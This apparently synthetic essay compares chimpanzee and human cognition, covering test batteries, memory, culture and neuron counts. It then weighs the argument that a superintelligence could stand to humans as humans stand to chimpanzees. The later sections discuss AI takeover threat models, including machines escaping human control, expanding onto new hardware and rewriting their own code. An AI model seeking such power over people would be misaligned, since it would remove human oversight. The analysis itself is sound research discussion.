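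Researchers could also measure how much effort it takes to find a new failure. Google DeepMind has opened a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). One contest gives only one data point. If the organisers repeated it for each generation of models and recorded the hours entrants spent searching, a steep rise in hours per failure would suggest that the gaps were becoming rare. If the hours per failure stayed flat while average scores rose, that would suggest a lasting difference. A parallel search for questions that people get wrong would show how many such failures to expect from any capable mind.

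Finally, researchers could repair one weakness and test whether the repair also protects against related ones that the developers have not seen. The Go defences were an early test of this, and they mostly failed against new attacks. Language models learn from far more varied material than Go programs, so repairs to them may generalise better.

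## Cognitive differences between chimpanzees and humans

The chimpanzee comparison assumes that humans are ahead of chimpanzees mainly because humans are more intelligent. Psychologists have compared the two species by giving them the same problems. They often test young children instead of adults, because an adult's score also reflects schooling and decades of learning from other people. The gap is wide for some abilities and almost absent for others, and researchers disagree about why.

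### One set of tests for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and were ten years old on average. Each ape or child did 16 tasks over three to five hours. Ten were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward while its container moved. Six were about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. "Theory of mind" in the table below is the ability to work out what others see, want or know.

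| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| *All physical tasks* | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| *All social tasks* | 74% | 36% | 33% |

Children and chimpanzees tied on causality overall, but their scores on the individual tasks differed widely. Children did better on three of the four, for example finding hidden food from the noise it made (85% against 61%). The chimpanzees made up the difference on the fourth, using a stick to reach a reward, which 74% of them managed, compared with only 23% of the children. That task had a single trial, and without it the average on physical tasks would be about 73% for children and 67% for chimpanzees. The social average also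 depends heavily on a few trials, because the social learning scale had only three. Without that scale, the children's lead on social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20, still several times their lead on physical tasks.

Herrmann and colleagues think humans have specialised skills for communicating with, learning from and understanding others, and that children use these skills to learn everything else. They conclude that humans did not simply evolve more general intelligence, because that should have put the children ahead by about the same amount in every domain. But they acknowledge that children may instead be better at reasoning about hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's intentions.

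The experimenters were all human, which might have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no significant effect when apes replaced the human experimenter, and that the children were actually shyer during the test than the apes. The age difference is a more serious limitation. A ten-year-old chimpanzee is close to adulthood, while a child of two and a half still has most of its development ahead, so the scores help to show when the two species diverge in development, but not how far apart they are as adults.

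It is also unclear how well the battery can detect differences in ability between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. Either these animals are about as able as apes or the tasks are too coarse to separate them, in which case the tie between chimpanzees and children on the physical tasks is weaker evidence of equal ability.

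### Memory for numbers

One chimpanzee has become famous for beating university students at a memory test. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa taught six chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9 on a touch screen. They then flashed five numerals, covered each with a white square, and had the chimpanzee touch the squares in numerical order. Random touches would produce the right order once in 120 attempts on average.

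The best performer was Ayumu, a young male. Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* reports that when the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the nine students were right about 80% of the time. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to explore the screen, the students' accuracy fell to about 40% while Ayumu's remained near 80%. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. Ayumu's mother, Ai, scored below the human average.

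Ayumu, the chimpanzee, had practised the task over many sessions, while the students had not practised it. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the same task, and both matched him. The samples of two people and one chimpanzee are both small, but the results are enough to undermine the claim that the species differ in this ability.

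People usually do better than chimpanzees on longer or more complicated memory tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi's 2024 review, *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, reports that with six numerals, chimpanzees with a year of practice got 65% right and people got 80%. In the card game where players turn over two cards at a time to find pairs, chimpanzees and macaques could keep track of fewer than four cards, while people could keep track of more than 12.

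### Copying others and building on what they do

Chimpanzee traditions vary between communities, which fish for termites in different ways, and some crack nuts while their neighbours do not. Cumulative culture, in which each generation inherits and improves knowledge and techniques, requires more, because someone has to learn an existing technique well enough to add to it.

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children a puzzle box that opened in three stages, each with a better reward than the last. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, some of the chimpanzees and capuchins learned the one-stage and two-stage solutions from others, but only the children imitated the full three-stage solution. The children who got furthest tended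 to be those involved in social behaviours that included teaching.

That association does not prove that teaching was the cause, since quick children might both solve more stages and have more to teach. A later paper, *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, disputes the explanation and describes the case as "not closed". In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner argued that chimpanzees take longer to invent a behaviour and need to see it more often, so the data do not show that they lack cumulative culture altogether.

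Some researchers hold that apes never copy know-how. On this hypothesis, an ape that appears to have learned a technique from its neighbours has reinvented it, with only a few hints from them about where the food is or which objects matter. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues tested this hypothesis at a sanctuary in Zambia with a kind of vending machine. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball into a hole in the drawer and push the drawer shut.

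For three months, 66 chimpanzees in two groups had access to the machine and about 75 balls. None of them operated it, although each group once broke off the lid and took the peanuts. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Over 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned the skill, and all 14 had first seen at least nine successful demonstrations.

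This is good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others what they fail to invent. A thief took many of the recordings from the first three months, so part of the evidence that no chimpanzee succeeded on its own comes from the researchers' own observations. But they are unlikely to have missed an animal that had learned to get the peanuts. The skill spread slowly. A chimpanzee called Rachel succeeded after nine demonstrations, while another, Renate, watched 406 and never learned.

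A low rate of copying matters more when a technique has several steps. About 22% of the watching chimpanzees learned this skill. If a technique consisted of three successive improvements and each spread independently at that rate, only about one chimpanzee in 100 would learn all three. A good learner would probably pick up more than one, so the steps would not be independent, but each generation would still be likely to lose much of what the last had found. Some skills may not spread at all. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn*, four chimpanzees failed to learn to make and use sharp stone tools in six conditions, some of which included full demonstrations.

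### Changing their minds

Psychologists have long treated the ability to revise a belief given new evidence as a mark of human rationality. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested chimpanzees for this ability at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. They hid food in one of two boxes, gave a chimpanzee a clue that pointed to one box, and let it choose. They then gave it a clue that pointed to the other box and let it choose again.

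In the first experiment, the weak clue was a rattle from inside a box and the strong clue was a view of the food through a glass pane. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes the second experiment, in which a rattle was the strong clue and traces of food were the weak one. A chimpanzee could not do well in both experiments by always trusting sounds or always ignoring them. According to *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference summary of the work, the 15 chimpanzees changed their choice significantly more often when the weak clue came first.

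Three further experiments, which 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes, tried to find out how the chimpanzees did this:

- When the researchers took away the box with the strong clue, most chimpanzees chose the box with the weak clue over an empty one, so they had not forgotten it.
- Shaking the same box twice changed fewer minds than a new piece of evidence did.
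- Chimpanzees often switched when the researchers undermined a clue, for example by showing that a stone had made the rattle or that the "food" behind the glass was a picture.

The last result is the most informative because a stone in one box is not evidence of food in the other, so a chimpanzee that only moved towards the latest sign of food would have had no reason to switch. Christopher Krupenye, a psychologist who did not take part in the research, told Scientific American that the animals seem to have "a rather complex awareness", though nobody knows what form their thoughts take without language (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*).

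The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because news reports describe it differently. Scientific American reports that the chimpanzees "almost always" made the choice predicted by a model of rational belief revision. IFLScience's *Chimps Can Revise Beliefs When Confronted With Conflicting Evidence* reports that they made it two to three times as often as the alternative, which would be about 67% to 75% of the time. That rate is well above chance, but it means the chimpanzees still made many mistakes.

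Chimpanzees seem less responsive than humans to the opinions of others. The conference summary describes a study in which a competitor chose the opposite box. The 22 chimpanzees gave way more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.043). *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* found that apes reacted more to conflicting physical evidence and young children more to a peer who disagreed. Schleihauf suggests that people are distinctive because they "give and ask for reasons". Her colleague Jan Engelmann adds that people can weigh the reasons of thinkers who died thousands of years ago.

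### Brain size and numbers of neurons

A human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, roughly three and a half times as much as a chimpanzee's, which weighs a little under 400. The number of neurons is probably a more informative measure, since neurons do the processing and their density varies between species. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have developed a method for counting them. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, chimpanzees an estimated 28 billion and gorillas an estimated 33 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. Humans therefore have about 3.1 times as many as chimpanzees and 2.6 times as many as gorillas. Popular accounts often describe the human brain as three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Three is a fair summary of the difference in neurons, but four is too high by either measure.

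More exact ratios would be misleading because neuron counts vary widely. The human cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception and thought, has about 16 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each study some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others.

A large number of neurons does not by itself produce human abilities. The African elephant's brain is about three times as large as ours and has 257 billion neurons, as Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found in *The elephant brain in numbers*. But 97.5% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex.

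Apart from its total number of neurons, the human brain looks much as expected for a primate. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the expected weight for its number of neurons and the expected share of them in the cortex. The front of the cortex, which is important for planning and self-control, may be an exception. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* quotes early measurements that put this region at nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that the region's growth mostly continues a trend that began in a more distant ancestor.

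### Four explanations of the difference

| Explanation | What sets humans apart | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Words and grammar | Apes fail at reasoning that needs language, and improve when they learn symbols |
| Social skills | An early ability to understand others and learn from them | Toddlers lead apes on social tasks but not on physical ones |
| Cumulative culture | Knowledge that a community stores and improves | What people can do depends more on their community than on inborn brainpower |
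| Information capacity | More room to store information and pass it between mental systems | Apes have partial success at most tasks, and people learn and remember better in every domain |

*Language* has some direct support. To match a pair of identical cups with another identical pair rather than a mismatched one, an ape must compare relationships, not just objects. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees with tokens for "same" and "different" learn such tasks more easily than chimpanzees without them, and that children under four succeed only when they have words for the relationship. However, crows and their relatives can solve simple versions without symbols, and the chimpanzees at Ngamba Island weighed evidence without language.

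Language also needs its own explanation. In one study that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, a child and a bonobo, a close relative of the chimpanzee, received similar language training from the age of three months. The child's utterances averaged 1.91 morphemes (the smallest units of meaning) at age two and 3.19 nine months later, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he could express, including the difference between putting water in the coke and putting coke in the water, but he had trouble with requests that named two objects. A study of one child and one bonobo can't establish a general rule, but it suggests that exposure to language is not enough to develop it as humans do.

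Herrmann's colleague Michael Tomasello has developed an explanation based on social skills. Discover's *The Long Journey to Complex Thought* outlines his account of how these skills evolved. Early humans began to forage together, using gestures such as pointing to direct one another's attention, and later cooperated in larger groups. The results of Herrmann and colleagues fit the prediction fairly well, except on the causality tasks. They also found that the children were better than the apes at holding back an impulse, which is not a specifically social skill.

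Humans also outperform chimpanzees on some nonsocial tasks. In one, the learner has to find food under the odd one out of three wooden objects. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy, and children aged three to five needed 203. These children were older than the ones in the test battery, so they might already have benefited from adult teaching. Dogs are another difficulty for this view. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, yet have not developed cumulative culture. Social skills may be necessary for cumulative culture, but those that dogs have are not sufficient.

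The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes from *cumulative culture*, the sharing of information in communities and across generations, as Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), a scientific journal article, states the same view and contrasts cumulative culture with "innate brainpower". No single person could work out from scratch how to build an airliner or make a vaccine, so culture must account for much of what people can do.

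But culture cannot be the whole difference between the species. The bonobo had access to human culture from infancy and gained far less from it than the child did. Van Leeuwen's chimpanzees could copy a new skill, yet most of those that watched never learned it. Human children must have some inborn advantage in learning from a culture. Henrich's argument therefore explains how far human abilities have grown better than it explains why the process started only in humans.

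Cantlon and Piantadosi propose *information capacity* as the inborn part of the explanation. They argue that small increases in capacity can open up new kinds of thought. For example, a learner that can hold only three items in mind sees A, B, A and can't tell that the pair AB is repeating, but one that can hold four sees A, B, A, B and can pick up the rule. In a computer simulation, they looked for the shortest rule that would generate each possible sequence. For sequences of fewer than four or five items, the rule was generally no shorter than the sequence, so even a perfect learner could only memorise it. Analogies such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also have four parts.

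Much of the comparative evidence fits this account. When tested on telling sequences apart, people needed 30 trials to reach 90% accuracy, while macaques needed 400. Chimpanzees also have at least limited forms of most abilities that researchers once considered uniquely human, as the theory predicts.

Greater capacity does not explain the toddlers' social lead as easily. Cantlon and Piantadosi believe that children become able to combine four items between the ages of three and five, but the children in the test battery were two and a half and already far ahead on social tasks. They would probably answer that learning from others takes more capacity than learning alone, because the demonstrator sets the pace. They acknowledge that researchers have rarely compared the two kinds of learning across species. A good test would teach both species the same skill, both alone and from a demonstrator,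 and let the learner replay the demonstration at will. If chimpanzees still fell much further behind when learning from others than when learning alone, greater capacity would be an unlikely explanation.

The theory has two other weaknesses. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that human neurons are packed more densely, but *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* found that the human brain's weight is normal for its number of neurons. A larger total number of neurons would support their argument better. They also concede that capacity is difficult to measure directly. Without an independent measure, a defender of the theory can explain any ape's failure after the fact by claiming that the task required too much information.

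The most plausible account combines several of these explanations. Children seem to have a general advantage in learning and memory, as well as an unusually early interest in other people, and culture then multiplies the effect of both. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that their theory is compatible with some versions of the cultural explanation. The evidence does not yet show how much each factor contributes.

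### When the gap became visible

Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, but they began farming only about 12,000 years ago, building cities about 6,000 years ago and writing a little over 5,000 years ago. When people whose ancestors foraged until recently go to school, they learn to read as well as anyone else, so these inventions cannot have required a new kind of brain.

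The gap between humans and chimpanzees was already considerable before farming. By about 50,000 years ago, people had fire and complex tools and had crossed the sea to Australia. Chimpanzees have stayed in the forests and woodlands of Africa, and Cantlon and Piantadosi note that animals in the wild rarely use one tool to make another. But most of what now makes the contrast so obvious, such as cities, machines and medicine, comes from the last few per cent of human history.

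Cumulative culture explains this delay better than a difference in inborn ability, which is not a sufficient explanation by itself. Knowledge grows slowly while groups are small and scattered, and faster once more people can exchange and record what they know. Climate probably mattered too. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that the earlier climate had made farming difficult for people who were already capable of it.

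## The argument from the gap between chimpanzees and humans

The human advantage over chimpanzees, however slowly it developed, now lets people decide where chimpanzees can live. Many writers on AI argue that if a modest difference between two apes led to such an unequal relationship, a machine with a similar lead over people could put us in the chimpanzees' position. Some use the comparison only to show that minds better than ours are possible, while others use it to predict what living with such a mind would be like.

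### From Yudkowsky's scale to the gorilla problem

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes a diagram he used in lectures. He argues that people in everyday life picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a much longer line, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The rest was for minds that do not exist yet, such as a computer the size of Jupiter. The village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, so Yudkowsky considers them far closer to each other in "brain design" than either is to a chimpanzee. He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was the genius.

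The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky put the disagreement down to culture, since he had grown up with science fiction about planet-sized minds. That doesn't answer the objection. The two men may have been measuring different things, Yudkowsky the design of minds and Hofstadter their performance. Einstein's brain was built much like anyone else's, but his contribution to physics was enormous, while the village idiot contributed as little as the chimpanzee. A small difference in design can make a large difference in performance, just as correcting one line of code can make a program that always crashes work. The diagram therefore can't show how far apart people are in ability, which has to be measured separately.

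In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a point about power that he calls the "gorilla problem". As Campanella (2024) retells it, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by chance around ten million years ago, and humans came to dominate the world. Russell told the NZ Herald that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", and he does not want people to be in the same position with superintelligent machines.

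Yudkowsky returned to chimpanzees in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). François Chollet, who created a popular software library for neural networks, had argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible because a mind depends on its body, surroundings and culture. Yudkowsky answered many of his points by applying them to apes. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, he wrote, and this "didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps". More generally, he argued that anyone who claims superhuman intelligence is impossible should explain why the same argument wouldn't have ruled out humans.

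People still use the comparison. In an interview broadcast on October 20, 2026, the entrepreneur Elon Musk said it was hard to imagine people controlling digital intelligence if it became a million times greater than biological intelligence, since chimpanzees can't give orders to people. He thought it might have little interest in ruling us, much as people seldom interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, according to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言：未来AI看人类就像看黑猩猩* (2026). Népszava's *Elon Musk* reports a similar remark from an interview in July. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) makes the point with pets, arguing that people keep rabbits rather than tigers because they can physically restrain a rabbit, and that until now nobody has had to apply this principle to intelligence.

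### A modest reading and a strong reading

On a modest reading, the comparison shows only that human intelligence is not the maximum. Chollet argued that if brainpower were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets either, yet people have walked on the Moon. So the smartest members of a species show little about what a different kind of mind could do.

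He also gives a genetic reason why geniuses are a poor guide. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, each of which half the population has. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so natural selection could rarely favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species. Einstein probably had a better-tuned version of the usual human brain and no major component that other people lack.

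The comparison works well as a counterexample, because a counterexample needs only one case. It refutes any argument against superhuman intelligence that would also have ruled out intelligence greater than an ape's. It gives no evidence that machines will surpass us, but the results in chess, Go and mathematics already provide some.

The strong reading is that a superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. It depends on four premises:

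1. Humans are ahead of chimpanzees because individual human minds are better at thinking.
2. The change in the brain that made them better was small.
3. A similar step above human minds is possible.
4. Such a step would leave people as unable to understand a superintelligence, and as powerless against it, as chimpanzees are with us.

Evidence for one premise can weaken another. If a small change in the brain was enough to produce modern civilisation, something else, such as culture, probably contributed much of the difference, and individual minds explain less of it. Evidence that individual minds explain nearly all of it would mean that the change in the brain was probably not so small.

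### Individual minds and accumulated culture

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares dividing the credit for the human advantage over chimpanzees to dividing the credit for an investment portfolio's return. If a portfolio of shares and bonds returned 20% last year, the better the shares did, the worse the bonds must have done. Similarly, the more of the human advantage someone attributes to writing or to a large population, the less is left to attribute to better brains. He also gives the obvious objection that the causes work together. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years.

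In a simple model, a species' capability equals its individual skill multiplied by its accumulated knowledge. Suppose chimpanzees have 1 unit of each, while people have 3 units of skill and 1,000 of knowledge.

| | Skill | Knowledge | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| People without their accumulated knowledge | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| People | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| An AI with three times human skill and the same knowledge | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

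People are 3,000 times as capable as chimpanzees. The AI exceeds people in skill by the same factor that people exceed chimpanzees, but it is only three times as capable as people. To be 3,000 times as capable, it would also have to use its extra skill to multiply the stock of knowledge by another thousand.

A small improvement in learning ability can greatly increase how much knowledge a species retains. The AI researcher Richard Ngo illustrates this with invented numbers in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. If each generation has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly from the last, the skill survives for ten generations on average, including the inventor's. If the chance is 95%, it survives for 20, and if it is 99%, for 100. A species that became slightly better at learning might therefore suddenly keep far more of what its members discovered. In that case, better individual learning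 would have started the process, but most of the resulting advantage would come from accumulated knowledge.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom gives a reason to think individual minds matter more than this. He accepts that technological civilisation needs collective intelligence, but points out that many distinctively human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers. Ants have large and orderly societies without those abilities, and chimpanzees don't acquire them even when people train them intensively.

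The hunter-gatherers show that human abilities don't require a large population. But even an isolated band inherits a language, ways of making fire and weapons, and knowledge of which plants are poisonous, so this evidence leaves open what people could do without culture. The trained chimpanzees and the bonobo who received language training are better evidence of an inborn difference, because they had access to human culture and gained little from it.

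Chollet argues that human intelligence depends on culture, citing children who grew up in the wild and reportedly never acquired normal language. Yudkowsky replies that the visual cortex also develops badly in a child who never sees light, but light doesn't contain the instructions for seeing. Evolution had no reason to make the visual cortex able to develop without light, because nearly every child had it. Similarly, a child may need other people to develop intelligence even if much of the underlying ability is inborn.

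It is also hard to tell which inborn difference came first. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that people kept evolving for about ten thousand generations after culture began to affect who survived. Children's unusual eagerness to learn from others might have started cumulative culture, or it might have evolved later because culture made it an advantage. Tests on living apes and children can't distinguish these possibilities.

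The importance of culture does not necessarily make AI less worrying. The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that human intelligence is mainly collective, so a machine that outperforms individuals hasn't surpassed it. This is a good reason to compare AI with groups. The article also says that AI systems do not cooperate, but developers now run teams of AI agents that divide up work and exchange results. And if accumulated knowledge is what makes people powerful, AI already starts with much of it, because language models learn from a large part of what people have written.

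### How small was the change?

Yudkowsky infers from the size of the human brain that large gains in intelligence don't always need vastly more computing power. He says the human brain is four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but his argument works equally well with the more accurate factor of three. Human ancestors got from stone tools to physics without needing brains a hundred times as large, which is evidence against the view that each further gain in intelligence requires many times more hardware than the last.

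He thinks that most of the difference lies in how the brain processes information. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough, early members of the human lineage would probably have evolved into modern people in much less than five million years. But nobody has listed the design changes that this explanation needs. The human brain looks much as expected for a primate, so the changes may have been few, or researchers may not yet know how to find them.

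The genetic similarity between chimpanzees and humans doesn't settle how much an engineer would have to discover to close the gap between them. Yudkowsky mentions that people share 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees. The human genome has about three billion letters, so the other 5% would be about 150 million. Most of those differences probably have no important effect, but a few thousand that matter could still be a lot to discover.

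Yudkowsky also argues from the growth of hominid brains. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same amount of thinking with 19%, and more thinking would bring little extra benefit, natural selection would favor saving the energy or using it elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Brains should then shrink as they become more efficient. But hominid brains became larger and used more energy. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements in the brain's design made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that the benefits of extra thinking were not falling sharply.

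This is reasonable evidence that greater intelligence kept benefiting our ancestors, but there are other explanations for brain growth. One is that energy became easier to obtain. According to a summary of Joseph Henrich's work in the discussion under the online post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, processing food allowed people to have smaller stomachs and bigger brains. Our ancestors could then have sustained larger brains even if each increase in size brought less benefit than the one before. Another explanation is social competition. If a bigger brain helped its owner outwit neighbours, everyone's brain could grow without the group becoming much better at anything else.

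Yudkowsky himself warns that the growth in brain size is weak evidence of how much intelligence a larger brain adds. Evolution selects for surviving children, and the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many contemporaries considered the cleverest person alive, had only one. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, so there has probably been no strong pressure for larger brains in recent evolutionary history. That could be because more intelligence stopped being useful to hunter-gatherers, because larger brains stopped providing it, or because the disadvantages of larger brains became too great. Only the second explanation would suggest a limit on intelligence itself, and that limit might apply only to brains built like ours.

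### Can the step happen again?

Even a small, simple change might be possible only once. The writer Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) that humans differ from chimpanzees by two steps "from zero to one". We acquired symbolic language, which lets us represent and develop complex ideas, and we began to build on the technology of earlier generations. A species with no physics can develop theories that predict the motion of the planets, but after that it can only make the predictions more accurate. Similarly, it can begin to harvest energy beyond what it eats, but after that it can only harvest more. Vinding concludes that AI may improve on human knowledge and technology but can't repeat these first steps.

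Part of this is certainly right, because no AI will repeat the step of being the first thing on Earth to have language or science. But many inventions take people from zero to one at something, including the first aeroplane and the first vaccine. Yudkowsky observes that all gains are one-time gains in a way, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. Other large steps may remain even if people can't repeat earlier ones. Chimpanzees also weren't quite at zero, because they learn some techniques from one another, so even the step Vinding describes was partly an improvement on something that already existed.

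Yudkowsky had considered the one-time-gain objection seven years earlier and worked through several replies to it. If the great gain came from crossing the threshold of being able to pass on knowledge at all, people could be only 1% of the way past it. We pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, while thousands of copies of an artificial Einstein might exchange complete skills.

But the first 1% could matter more than everything after it. In a simplified version of his example, a group's progress depends on its size multiplied by the share of knowledge its members pass on.

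| Group | Share of knowledge passed on | Size × share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million individuals | 0% | 0 |
| 1,000 individuals | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 individuals | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million individuals | 1% | 1 million |

A thousand individuals who pass on 1% outdo any number who pass on nothing. Passing on everything would help the thousand greatly, but they would still fall far behind humanity, with 100 million people who pass on 1%. This result depends on the group having only a thousand members, and software is easy to copy. With 100 million copies that shared everything, the figure in the last column would be 100 million, a hundred times the human figure.

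Yudkowsky then asks why, if the important threshold lay in the distant past, the printing press seems to have brought greater gains than speech or writing. This is a good sign that better ways of sharing knowledge can still have large effects long after the first ones appeared, though it is less clear that printing caused the gains. China had printing for centuries before Europe did, but the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Printing also helped people with ordinary brains share what they knew, so it supports further gains from culture more directly than it supports further gains from individual intelligence.

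Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed important thresholds but is "extremely skeptical" that none remain. He mentions things a machine might do that people can't, such as expanding onto new hardware, rewriting its own code and following very long chains of reasoning without a mistake. At least one of these advantages would probably matter, but nobody has shown that any would matter as much as language did, as the strong reading requires.

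Yudkowsky's best example of a machine overtaking accumulated human knowledge is AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself, without any records of human games. Within three days it played far better than people. He sees no strong reason why an AI couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning. Go makes this unusually easy, though, because a program can play millions of games quickly and the rules always determine who has won. A machine that invented a new theory of ageing would have to test it on living things.

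### Evolution and engineering

Hominids became far more capable in a few million years, which is short by evolutionary standards. Some writers infer that AI may also improve suddenly once it reaches a certain point. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes this. He writes that chimpanzee evolution "is not primarily selecting for making and using technology" (quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*). Chimpanzees need to find fruit and get along with their group, and inventing things contributes little to their survival. Simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Once conditions favoured those changes, progress was fast because such simple improvements were still available.

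Christiano argues that engineers, unlike evolution, try to make AI useful all along. They should therefore find the simple improvements early, and usefulness should increase more steadily. He adds that evolution can't select for traits because they will benefit distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, even though the group gains a lot.

The argument weakens the case for a *sudden* jump more than the case for a large gap. Steady progress could still take AI as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, but people would have years of experience with the systems in between, which would change their relationship with AI. The gap between chimpanzees and people looks so stark partly because every intermediate species, such as *Homo erectus*, has died out.

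Ngo considers Christiano's argument plausible but far from conclusive, since it depends on two uncertain claims. He estimates a chance of about 50% that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and about 30% that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful improvements to AI. If the two claims were independent, the chance that both are true would be about 15%. Ngo stresses that his estimates are very rough.

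The first figure may be too low. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* points out that such changes must have existed, because otherwise humans could hardly have evolved. Ngo's own analysis leaves it uncertain how simple they were. He considers three main explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture: it may not have been useful to them without better general and social skills (40%), natural selection may not have favoured it directly (45%), or it may have been too complex for them to acquire (15%). Only the second fits Christiano's argument well.

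The second figure concerns engineers, who have overlooked important ideas before. Ngo cites the field's neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. He also notes that an idea found late may have a larger effect, since researchers can immediately apply it with far more computing power than they had earlier. Developers also often train AI on whatever is easy to measure, so they may neglect an important ability for much the same reason that evolution did. These possibilities make some jumps likely, but none of them shows that a jump will be as large as the one between apes and people.

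Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects the related argument that AI training may produce an internal learning process that improves much faster than the training itself, much as human learning outpaced genetic evolution. One reason to doubt the parallel is that developers can already save and copy everything a model has learned during training. Most of what a chimpanzee learns disappears when it dies, so the first species that could keep a large share of its knowledge gained a great deal at once. AI developers can't repeat that gain.

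### From cognition to power

People could lose power to a superintelligence whether or not they understood it, just as a chess player can lose a game and afterwards understand every move. The claim that a superintelligence would gain power over people therefore needs its own evidence, and the comparison with chimpanzees offers only one case of a more intelligent species gaining power over a less intelligent one.

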